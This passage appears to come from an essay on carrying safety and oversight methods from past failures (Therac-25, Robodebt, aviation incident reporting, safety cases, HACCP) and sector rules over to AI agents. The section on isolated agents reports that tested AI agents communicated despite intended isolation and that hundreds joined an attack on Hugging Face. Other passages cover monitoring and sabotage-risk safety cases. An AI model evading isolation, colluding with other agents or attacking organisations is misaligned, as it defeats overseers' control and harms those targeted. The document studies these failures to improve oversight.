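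After two overdoses at a hospital in Texas, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. His students had been blowing the machine's fuses by typing in unusual ways. The fault was only a nuisance on that machine because separate protective circuits kept the beam off.

AECL had in effect assumed that the software was safe by itself, but the old machines' record was evidence only about the software and interlocks together. Engineers could have checked this assumption by investigating every blown fuse on the Therac-20, or by running the old software with the interlocks disconnected and no patient in the room. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

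Reuse was only part of the cause. A different programming error caused the last overdose, and Leveson and Turner also blame poor software engineering. Still, the Therac-20 suggests that companies using AI agents should count what each safeguard blocks before removing any of them. If a spending limit blocks all 100 wrong payments an agent attempts during a pilot, the record of completed payments will show no wrong payments, and a company that then removes the limit won't know what it had been preventing.

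An investigation should also find out what each safeguard depends on. In *The Therac-25*, an article written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An emergency stop offers little protection if the agent's own software has to carry out the command.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients demands for money that many of them did not owe. For years before the scheme, the government had compared the earnings people declared with their tax records. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the country's acting ombudsman, the comparison found about 300,000 mismatches a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. They asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, required the employer to supply payroll records. As a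 last resort, they could use income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the period of employment.

The department changed this process in stages:

| Stage | Cases | Who dealt with the person | When the department averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier process | about 20,000 a year | a compliance officer | as a last resort |
| Pilot, 2015 | 2,600 | staff, by phone | before or during the call |
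| Interim process, from July 2015 | 100,000 | a compliance officer | when the person gave no reply or an incomplete one |
| Online system, from July 2016 | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 | a website, with a helpline that the first letters left out | when the person did not reply, left gaps or accepted the tax figure |

Averaging assumes that people earn steadily. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. If the tax record lists the job as lasting all year, averaging assigns $500 of income to every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the student appears to have been overpaid by $200 in each of the 13 fortnights, a false debt of $2,600. Glenn describes a real case in which an employer's record covered a whole year, although the woman said she had left in November. Her debt of $5,874.53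 later fell to zero.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that income averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. Officers had already been averaging incomes by hand in the interim process, so automation did not create the legal problem, and more staff following the same rule would not have solved it. Averaged income had never been sound enough evidence to establish a debt by itself, so this part of Robodebt did not fail because a sound method was moved to a new setting or a larger scale.

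Cutting human review broke an operating assumption. In the earlier process, officers used a mismatch to decide where to look, then obtained better evidence. Under the online system, the department stopped asking employers for records and left people to find payslips that could be six years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) points out that the information going into the calculation had changed, even though the calculation itself had not.

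The larger scale then increased the number of people affected. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. Officers had previously investigated about that many in a year. In both the earlier process and the online system, about 20 percent of mismatches led to no debt once the person had explained. At that rate, 20,000 reviews would question about 4,000 people who owed nothing, and 783,000 would question about 157,000. Glenn objects to calling this 20 percent an error rate, since it can be reasonable to ask about a mismatch. The figure also excludes false debts that nobody challenged. The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

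Appeals did little to reveal the problem. According to Terry Carney, a law professor interviewed by the University of Sydney (2023), the appeals tribunal dealt with only about 5 in 10,000 of the unlawful debts.

The department could have recalculated a random sample of averaged debts from payroll records before expanding. Glenn found that the department had not estimated how many debts were too high or too low, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample. The pilot's appeal rate of 2 percent did not show that the debts were accurate, because only 40 percent of people had contacted the department after the first letter. The rest may have agreed, or they may not have understood the letter or received it. The pilot and the interim process also had staff who could listen to explanations, so neither tested what would happen when people used the website alone.

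A legal check did find the other problem. LSJ reports that another department, Social Services, warned in January and February 2015 that the plan might need new legislation, but the proposal that reached Cabinet did not disclose the intended use of averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that future proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that officials document the basis for their assumptions.

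### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Oversight of AI agents can depend on the assumption that agents will not work together, which had no counterpart in these older cases. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test in July 2026 had communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. Limits and monitors designed for single agents may therefore be inadequate for a group, so an organisation needs to test whether its agents are isolated and monitor what they do collectively.

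### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers have rules for deciding when a good record justifies reuse. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows a "proven in use" argument. The organisation must show, from operating experience with a specific version of a component, that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The conditions and demands the component will face must also be comparable to those it faced before. Ariane 4's launches would not have met this requirement for Ariane 5, which had a different flight path. The Therac-20's record would not have justified using its software without the interlocks.

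ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, adds numbers. For its strictest safety level, the rate of relevant incidents must be below one in a billion hours, with 70 percent confidence. If no incident has occurred, the required number of hours (T) follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three:

`e^(−r × T) = 0.3, so T is about 1.2 / r`

Here r is the highest acceptable incident rate per hour. If r is one in a billion, the component needs about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. Ten thousand copies of an agent's monitor running day and night would take almost 14 years to accumulate those hours. A million copies would take 50 days, but if they all handled similar tasks, their hours would provide less evidence than the total suggests.

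Most agents don't need to meet a standard written for brakes and steering. But the other conditions are hard to meet at any level of risk. The monitor has to stay the same, but a vendor may replace its model several times a year. The organisation must also learn of any incidents, and some, such as a leaked document, may go unnoticed.

Comparable use is easiest to establish for a narrow safeguard. If a rule in code blocks payments above $500, an organisation can compare currencies, payment amounts and the ways an agent can send money. Judging whether two open-ended office assistants do comparable work is much harder. People who approve actions also change with experience, and attackers adapt to the protections they meet, so hours of safe operation last year may be poor evidence of how either will behave now.

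### A list of assumptions for the next user

Suppliers often have to build a component before they know which vehicle will contain it. ISO 26262 calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and the safety requirements, and the carmaker must verify them. If an assumption is false, someone has to change the component or the vehicle. The Ariane Board similarly argued that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its limits, and asked engineers to identify the implicit assumptions in their flight software.

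A supplier could provide such a list for an agent's oversight. Suppose the hospital pharmacy wants to adopt the shop's refund agent, along with its approval step and a monitor. The list might begin like this:

| Supplier's assumption (invented) | How the hospital could verify it |
|---|---|
| Every action passes through the monitor before it takes effect | Try a harmless action with each tool and look for it in the monitor's log |
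| Requests contain fewer than 5,000 tokens | Measure a month of real requests |
| The reviewer's screen contains the facts needed to recognise a mistake | Ask pharmacists to judge old cases from the screen, then compare their answers with the full records |
| Somebody will report a mistake that gets through | Find out who discovered past mistakes, and how late |

The third check should show the pharmacy that its screen lacks the temperature history. A list like this could go directly into a safety case, and producing it would take far less effort than a billion hours of operation.

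However, suppliers can list only the assumptions they know about. On Ariane, the partners had knowingly agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the Board found that the volume of documents obscured the decision from outside reviewers. A learned monitor may depend on an assumption that nobody chose. Fomin's probes, for example, could have learned to recognise the dataset a prompt came from, and a developer who hadn't tested for that would not have listed it. Customers would therefore still need to test the monitor on their own cases.

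Assumptions about people are also hard to verify once and for all. A hospital can confirm in March that reviewers have two minutes for each request, then lose half its staff in June. It would have to repeat the check whenever staffing, workload or the agent's tasks changed.

### Selection and hindsight

The Ariane inquiry provides strong evidence about the cause of one failure. Engineers recovered both guidance units, examined the code and used flight data to reproduce the chain of events in a simulation. This evidence does not show how often reuse fails, because organisations hold such inquiries only after disasters.

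Suppose 1,000 companies reuse an oversight design, and 900 of them leave an important assumption unchecked. Three of the 900 have serious accidents, while none of the other 100 does. Investigators will find an unchecked assumption at all three companies, but the other 897 also left one unchecked and had no accident. The lack of accidents among the 100 companies that checked is also weak evidence that checking helps, because at the same rate of one accident per 300 companies, we would expect an average of only 0.33 accidents among them.

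Hindsight also makes the important clue easier to see. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how a historical event had ended rated that ending as more likely than other people did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. An investigator who reads about Ariane's three unprotected variables already knows which one destroyed the rocket. The Board acknowledged that the project's reviews had successfully handled thousands of other problems and that this kind of design error was hard to detect. Glenn made a similar concession about Robodebt. The Social Services warnings are better evidence that officials could have foreseen the legal problem, because they date from before the scheme began.

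An inquiry's remit affects what it finds. Glenn did not examine the policy behind Robodebt, and was satisfied that the system could calculate debts accurately if it had the right information. Most of his recommendations concerned letters, evidence and support for the people who received the letters. Following only those recommendations could have made the scheme clearer and more helpful but left it unlawful.

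Investigators may also lack evidence or have reasons to be cautious. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so there is little information about how AECL developed the software. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data left out a small part of the relevant activity. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings.

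The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies systematically log serious misbehaviour by agents, and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. This would reduce reliance on a few famous accidents, although the log would still omit deployments that had no trouble.

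## Regulatory methods carried from one industry to another

METR's proposed log of agents' misbehaviour resembles the incident reporting system that American aviation has used for fifty years. Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation around 2000, so there is a long record of which parts did not carry over. Safety cases and a method of analysing food hazards have similar histories, and supporters of AI regulation now propose borrowing more methods, mainly from aviation and nuclear power.

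### Incident reporting, from aircraft to hospitals

In October 1974 United Airlines had an incident that it discussed only within the company. That December a TWA flight crashed in similar circumstances and killed 92 people. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both among the events that led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

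The Federal Aviation Administration can fine pilots and suspend their licences, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about safety problems. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency therefore had NASA receive the safety reports. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the sender. The FAA also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if it involved no crime or accident, it was the person's first in five years, and they reported it within ten days. However, NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached, and the FAA can still act on a violation it learns about from another source.

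Many hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation without its protections for the people who report. Macrae (2015) writes in *The problem with incident reporting* that hospital staff often report to their own superiors, who may filter out bad news or use a report to discipline someone. Airline staff typically report to an independent safety team that answers to the board. A decade later, the *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* still found that punitive workplaces were a major deterrent to reporting.

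The two systems also differ in volume. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 per working day, and two analysts screen each one within five working days. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) lists 804,069 incidents from January to March 2026, about 30 times the American aviation rate. Of those with a recorded degree of harm, 94.2 percent involved little or no physical harm. Macrae objects to treating a rising number of reports as a success, because repeated reports of the same problem suggest that nobody has fixed it. When he wrote, falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the national system.

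He mainly criticizes what happens after a report arrives. Patient-safety reformers hoped for the medical equivalent of an "orange wire", a defective part that one airline discovers and every airline then replaces. Airlines could do this because aviation had systematically investigated serious accidents for decades before it collected voluntary reports. Health care had no such history and mostly built databases.

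| | US aviation | Health care in England |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report? | NASA, which cannot punish the sender | often the sender's own managers, then a national database |
| How many reports? | 106,087 in 2023 | 804,069 in three months of 2026 |
| Who reads them first? | two specialist analysts | mainly the organisation where the incident happened |
| When did an independent national investigator begin work? | 1967, before the reporting system | 2017, long after the reporting system |

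Aviation has not completely avoided the problem of report volume. NASA's figures work out to one safety alert for every 194 reports through 2013, but one for every 597 from 2014 to 2023. Analysts could be missing hazards, but the drop could also mean that more people now report the same hazard or that fewer serious hazards remain.

Later assessments mostly support Macrae. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply from researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 primary care reports, agrees that simply collecting more reports is undesirable but sees value in targeting particular groups of staff. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) summarises an article that suggests concentrating on what each hospital or clinic can learn locally. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* finds a serious lack of data showing that reporting has improved care,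 and calls doctors' reluctance to take part a critical problem. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, finds that lack of time and badly designed forms also discourage staff.

Macrae acknowledges strong examples of hospitals learning from serious incidents, so none of this proves that reporting has failed. The number of reports can't show whether reporting works, because it rises both when staff become more open and when care becomes more dangerous.

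England has since added one of the missing parts, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). It published 16 investigation reports in the year covered by its latest annual report. At the current rate, staff record about 3.2 million incidents a year, or roughly 200,000 for each report. This ratio exaggerates the gap between incidents and investigations, because HSSIB studies system-wide risks and leaves most incidents to local investigators.

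HSSIB can offer witnesses a "safe space", meaning it may disclose what they say only in exceptional circumstances. The UK government's *Health Bill* (2026) impact assessment, published in May, describes a plan to abolish HSSIB and move its work into the regulator that inspects hospitals, with barriers to keep witnesses' information from the inspectors. The plan would have put investigation and enforcement in the same body, which the FAA chose to avoid in 1975. By late October, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet listed new proposals that preserve HSSIB's current legal status.

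Incident reporting has also transferred poorly from hospitals to general practice. All 205 NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, recorded incidents in early 2026, but only 9.2 percent of general practices did. A family doctor's practice may have nobody whose job includes reporting safety incidents.

Reports about AI agents may be easy to collect because software can file them automatically. But the monitor in the earlier calculation raised about 100,000 false alarms a day, 245 times as many reports as NASA's analysts receive, and logging every alarm would repeat the hospitals' mistake on a larger scale. The protections for people who report problems would also need to be redesigned. Aviation mainly protects individuals who fear for their licences, whereas an engineer who reports an agent's misbehaviour may fear the employer, and the employer may fear regulators and customers.

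### Safety cases and the settings they describe

Britain developed safety cases for hazardous industries such as nuclear power and extended them to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that regulators had previously relied on rules about product design. A company could follow those rules without examining how its own system might fail. A safety case makes the company do that examination. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, thought its main purpose was for the company to satisfy itself that its operations were safe.

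The armed forces kept the documents but sometimes lost that purpose. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In The Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, a danger that a careful safety case would have identified.

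The people who prepared the case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That record was less reassuring than it seemed, because engineers had added the duct and the refuelling equipment at different times after the original design, and crews now refuelled in the air more often. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to read the reports properly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method, but with shorter documents written by people who knew the aircraft, and a new name, "risk cases", to remind them that they were looking for risks.

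Sujan and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries. They suggested that hospitals use them to set out and discuss their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that care was acceptably safe. Hospitals generally had less developed safety management than those industries, so requiring proof might have encouraged box-ticking.

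A safety case depends on its stated operating context because the same evidence can support a claim in one setting and contradict it in another. In the earlier example of rare harms, the pilot would miss an average of 3.65 harms a year, so its safety case could include the claim that it misses fewer than five a year on average. With the same monitor, the full service would miss an average of 36,500 a year, so the claim would be false even though the evidence about the monitor is the same.

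Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, which includes the operating context. In their sketch for a hypothetical AI model, anyone with a free account can use the model online, and an AI assistant monitors for misuse. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, even allowing for a year of expected improvements in how people use it. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Publishing the model for anyone to download would also change the context, because the assistant could no longer monitor its use.

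Buhl and colleagues expect that safety cases for the most capable AI systems will often cover open-ended use by many people, a far wider scope than that of a safety case for an oil platform. The developer can't inspect every setting where the system is used, so the argument has to rely more on limits on what the model can do or on safeguards that work everywhere. A company whose agent has one job, such as processing refunds, can still describe the agent's users, its tools and the number of actions it takes.

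AI companies have since put part of the 2024 proposal into practice. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, provides for safety case reviews before the company releases models that reach certain dangerous capability levels, and before large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report that made a similar kind of argument about the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The company judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and accepted that overall conclusion, though it disagreed with parts of the argument. Outside review of this kind addresses one of the failures on the Nimrod, where the outside adviser had not read the documents it was supposed to check.

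There is little evidence in any industry that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues cite little empirical research on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Their separate effect is hard to measure because accidents are rare and industries usually adopt safety cases alongside other reforms. Safety cases are familiar in the nuclear sector, but the examples for AI in nuclear plants that Verma and Williams (2025) located for *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* concerned hypothetical systems.

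### Food safety plans for small kitchens

Food safety provides an example of a method failing when it moved to smaller organisations. In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury worked with NASA and the US Army on food for astronauts. Testing enough of a batch to be confident that it contained no dangerous bacteria would have left little to eat, so Pillsbury controlled the production process instead, using a method now called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

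A business using HACCP works out how its food could become dangerous and finds the steps, such as cooking, where control is essential. It sets a limit for each step, monitors it, and decides in advance what to do if the food misses the limit. It also checks that the plan works and keeps records. A factory that cans the same soup all day can have a food scientist set the temperature and an instrument record it, but a café may have two employees cooking 40 dishes from a menu that changes every week.

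From January 2006, a European Union regulation required almost every food business, including cafés, to have procedures based on hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Under its preamble, small businesses did not always need numerical limits, and good hygiene practice could sometimes replace the monitoring of control points. Britain's Food Standards Agency adapted these requirements for small caterers in "Safer food, better business", a pack of instruction sheets and a diary.

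| | Full HACCP in a factory | "Safer food, better business" in a café |
|---|---|---|
| Who analyses the hazards? | specialists, for each product | the agency, for common kitchen tasks |
| What shows that food is cooked? | a measured temperature and time | often a visible sign, such as steam or clear juices |
| What do staff record? | regular measurements | a daily signature and a note of anything that went wrong |
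| Who reviews the plan? | a technical team | the owner or manager, every four weeks |

The pack keeps HACCP's central idea of controlling dangerous steps before anyone eats the food, but moves most of the analysis to an agency that can do it once for thousands of kitchens. It is therefore less suitable for unusual methods. A café that starts vacuum-packing cooked meat needs a new analysis, because some dangerous bacteria grow without air. The records also contain less information, since a signature can't show whether the cook looked at the chicken.

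Keeping longer records does not necessarily make work safer. In 2005 an outbreak of E. coli in South Wales made more than 150 people ill, many of them schoolchildren, and killed a five-year-old boy. The public inquiry led by Hugh Pennington traced it to a butcher who supplied schools. The business had a written HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points) plan, but it used one vacuum-packing machine for both raw and cooked meat. The case shows that a written plan is a poor substitute for checking the work. Because the butcher also misled inspectors, we can't conclude from it that honest small businesses are unable to use HACCP.

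A dental practice with five employees is in a similar position if it buys a scheduling agent. It has nobody to write a safety case or calculate false alarm rates. A regulator or professional association could analyse common uses once and give practices a short list of checks, such as looking at every cancelled appointment at the end of the day. The list would have to state which uses it covers, because a practice might later let the agent order medicines.

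### Aviation and nuclear power as models for AI

These histories matter for proposals to govern AI like aviation or nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They cover early attempts to control nuclear weapons, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic safety regulation are the closest to the oversight of agents, and Hatz describes them as quite optimistic. Their proposals include requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below set thresholds, deciding in advance which incidents developers must report, and assigning liability as nuclear law does.

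Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology object that AI is software with many uses, that private companies dominate its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that many authors' arguments don't depend on the two fields being alike. They use nuclear history to describe strategic problems precisely, to make ambitious proposals conceivable, or to learn what won't work. For example, many works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most of the analyses also stress that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material.

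Someone who wants to copy a safety rule does need the relevant conditions to match. Four of those conditions are stable designs, agreed measures of harm, few operators and independent investigators. Robotaxis meet them better than a general-purpose office agent does:

| | Airlines and nuclear plants | Robotaxis | Office agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable designs | types that stay in service for decades | cars change slowly, software often | a vendor may replace the model several times a year |
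| Agreed measures of harm | crashes, deaths, radiation releases | crashes and injuries, but blocked streets are harder to count | disputed, and many errors go unnoticed |
| Few operators | licensed airlines, and over 400 reactors worldwide | a few licensed companies | a few developers, but any number of users |
| Independent investigators | permanent public bodies | road safety and transport regulators | mostly outside groups that companies invite |

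Design stability affects both certification and incident reporting. When an airline finds a defective wire, the same wire is probably in hundreds of other aircraft and will stay there until someone replaces it. A fault in an AI model may also affect every user, but the vendor could replace the model before investigators finish, so their report would describe a system that nobody uses. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that fast-changing capabilities also make it hard to audit a model before release. It also says that what to measure is more contested for AI than for an aircraft's airworthiness or a clinical trial's outcome.

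The number of operators matters because regulators can inspect only a limited number of sites. A nuclear regulator can visit each plant, but nobody could inspect every office that uses an AI agent. Regulators could instead require reports from the developers, who are few and often hold the logs. However, regulators may not be able to tell from a log whether an action was harmful in the office where it happened, just as Waymo's logs didn't show when its cars delayed an ambulance.

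Nuclear operators also have an unusually strong reason to help one another. Verma and Williams quote an industry saying, "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere", since one disaster can turn the public against all reactors. AI companies might fear the same from a major incident, but they might expect a smaller one to drive away only the customers of the company involved, which gives its competitors less reason to help.

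The fourth condition is different because governments can create it. Verma and Williams attribute the safe operation of existing reactors to decades of trial and error, training, shared information and oversight. Aviation's investigators were also a result of regulation. The lack of a permanent investigator for AI agents is therefore a reason to establish one rather than to reject aviation's methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests a similar starting point in its discussion of reporting harmful AI events, where it gives ASRS as an example of confidential reporting.

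Defenders of the analogies add that borrowing a method that fits imperfectly can be better than starting from nothing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* argues along similar lines, calling aviation and clinical research useful examples despite their differences from AI. This is plausible because a borrowed method comes with a record of mistakes. An AI regulator that reads Macrae can plan for investigators before it opens a database, whereas English hospitals took more than a decade to learn that they needed investigators.

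The evidence for the claim is mostly historical. Britain copied the confidential aviation system in 1982 and Canada in 1985, but both kept it within aviation. Borrowing gave hospitals and small kitchens a starting point, and both later received a version that suited them better. No study in these histories compares places that borrowed a method with similar places that designed their own, so the histories can't show which approach prevents more harm. Hatz's review covers how scholars use the nuclear analogy but doesn't show whether rules based on it work. Borrowing can also do damage when people trust the result too early, as they did with the Nimrod's safety case.

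Which industry to borrow from depends partly on whether people will cooperate. Aviation reporting relies on pilots who want others to learn from their mistakes, so it suits agents that fail by accident. Banks monitor transactions because some customers are trying to hide crimes, so their methods may suit agents that an attacker has hijacked. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on both industries, and on how drug side effects are tracked, in studying 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial production, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI system itself. A company that deploys an agent could likewise switch off a monitor or withhold its logs, so a regulator that borrows from banking would also need some way to check the company.

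## Rules for agents in different sectors, and permission granted in stages

Banking and medical regulators have begun to write rules for AI, but the rules differ on whether they cover agents and who has to check an agent's work. Suppose a bank uses the same agent in Frankfurt, Singapore and New York to approve or reject applications for personal loans and pay out the money. In each city, the bank has to find out who must check the agent's decisions, when, and whether that person can stop a payment.

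### One loan agent in three cities

In Frankfurt, the bank has to follow the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an agent is high-risk only if it is a product or safety component that EU product law already regulates, or if it serves one of eight listed areas of use. Assessing whether people are creditworthy is on the list, so the loan agent is high-risk, but an agent that books the bank's meeting rooms is not.

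Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the bank to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

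Neither article requires anyone to approve each loan. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The bank might therefore let the agent pay out loans while an employee watches a screen. But if a payment takes a second and the employee needs a minute to notice a wrong loan, the stop button can stop only later payments.

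The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duties will suit agents even then. In their view, the Act is designed for systems with clear boundaries at deployment and risks that stay fairly stable. An agent that gains new tools or takes on new tasks may have neither.

In Singapore, the bank answers to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). MAS expects institutions to match their controls, including human oversight, to the risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that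 institutions should therefore weigh how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it performed badly. Basic policies are enough for proofreading emails, but credit decisions need much closer scrutiny.

By October 2027, the bank needs an inventory of its AI systems and a way to assess their risks. It then has another year to put testing, monitoring and human control in place. MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful. For now, the guidelines cover the loan agent but leave the bank to decide who checks a loan and when.

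In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial companies proposed a more specific arrangement called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Fintech News Singapore says it lets institutions authorise an agent's action, call for human review and record the decision, all before the agent acts. Under SAFR, the bank would check the loan before paying it. However, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so the bank is free to ignore it. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) calls it industry-developed. The companies probably know which checks are practical, but they also had a reason to leave out expensive ones.

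In New York, the most relevant document is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the guidance in April to replace a version from 2011. It concerns the losses a bank can suffer by relying on a faulty or misused model. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", in which experts with enough knowledge, independence and influence review a model and get it changed if necessary. They also recommend that a bank reconsider its controls when it extends a model beyond its original use, which is sensible advice for anyone moving an oversight design to a new setting.

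If the loan agent consults a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers that model but not the agent that acts on its score, and the bank remains responsible for choosing suitable controls for the agent. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) confirms that the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, although the agencies can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that bankers have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The agencies did have a reason to wait, because the guidance they replaced had lasted 15 years and hasty rules for agents might have lasted as long.

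### Medical devices

American rules for medical devices start from the product's intended use, which determines what a clinician still has to check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before a company can sell them. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. A clinic can act on the system's result without an eye specialist interpreting the image. The company had to test the system for that one task, and the result leads to a referral or a later screening, not directly to treatment.

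Congress has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the medical device rules. Among other conditions, the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation without relying mainly on the software. The software is therefore regulated less partly because a person can check it. If clinicians have the information but no time to read it, the exclusion rests on a false assumption about how the software is used. An agent that orders medicines by itself would be hard to fit within the exclusion, because no clinician reviews its recommendation before it acts.

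| | Who checks? | When? | What can they stop? | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | trained staff at the organisation using the system | while the system is in use | a decision or the whole system | yes, if they are high-risk |
| MAS guidelines | the institution decides | the institution decides, according to risk | the institution decides, but must keep human control | yes, with more guidance possible |
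| SAFR | the institution's automatic checks, and a person when needed | before each action | the action | yes, but it is voluntary |
| US bank guidance | independent experts | usually before first use, then periodically | they can get the model changed or restricted | no |
| US device rules | the FDA and the manufacturer, often with a clinician | before sale and during use | the FDA can refuse or withdraw authorisation | only if the product is a device |

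The bank could satisfy all three cities by having a qualified employee approve every loan before payment, but none of the financial documents requires this. It also might not be safe, because people who approve a long series of harmless requests miss many of the harmful ones. If the bank instead does the minimum in each city, it could end up with three designs for the same agent and would have to test each one.

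### Separate governance teams in public bodies

Rules like these work only if someone in the organisation can do the checking. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials about how their agencies oversee digital projects. Three worked for federal agencies, two for state agencies and one for a municipal agency.

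In these agencies, separate people or units handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and they can veto a project. Project staff consult them at specific points, such as when a project starts, uses a new kind of data or adds a feature. After approving a project, they generally don't keep monitoring it.

Consulting a data protection officer only when someone starts a project or adds a feature makes sense for a program that calculates parking fees, because it does the same thing until somebody changes it. An agent can do something new without anyone changing it. Suppose a benefits office has an agent that reads letters and updates case files, and the data protection officer approved it in January. In April, a claimant encloses a medical report, and the agent copies the diagnosis into a file that the housing department can read. The office doesn't consult the officer about this,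 because no one has started a project or added a feature.

The agent could refer every unusual letter to the officer. But if one letter in 50 were unusual, an office receiving 500 letters a day would send the officer ten questions a day about this agent alone. Schmitz and colleagues found that consulting these units was already slow and often adversarial, and that some interviewees had reduced the scope of their projects before involving them. Reducing the scope might remove a risky feature, or it might remove a useful one that the specialists then never discuss.

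Schmitz and colleagues propose that the departments using an agent take over much of its daily oversight, while central specialists continue to test agents before deployment and occasionally audit them. A caseworker is more likely than a data protection officer to notice a diagnosis in the wrong file. She would need a screen that describes the agent's actions in terms of her work rather than technical measures.

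According to the same interviews, however, staff outside the digital units have heavy workloads and few digital skills, and tend to see such duties as a burden. If oversight moved to them, they could have too little time for each check, like the manager with nine seconds for each refund. The department would have to reduce their other work or use the time the agent saves for oversight.

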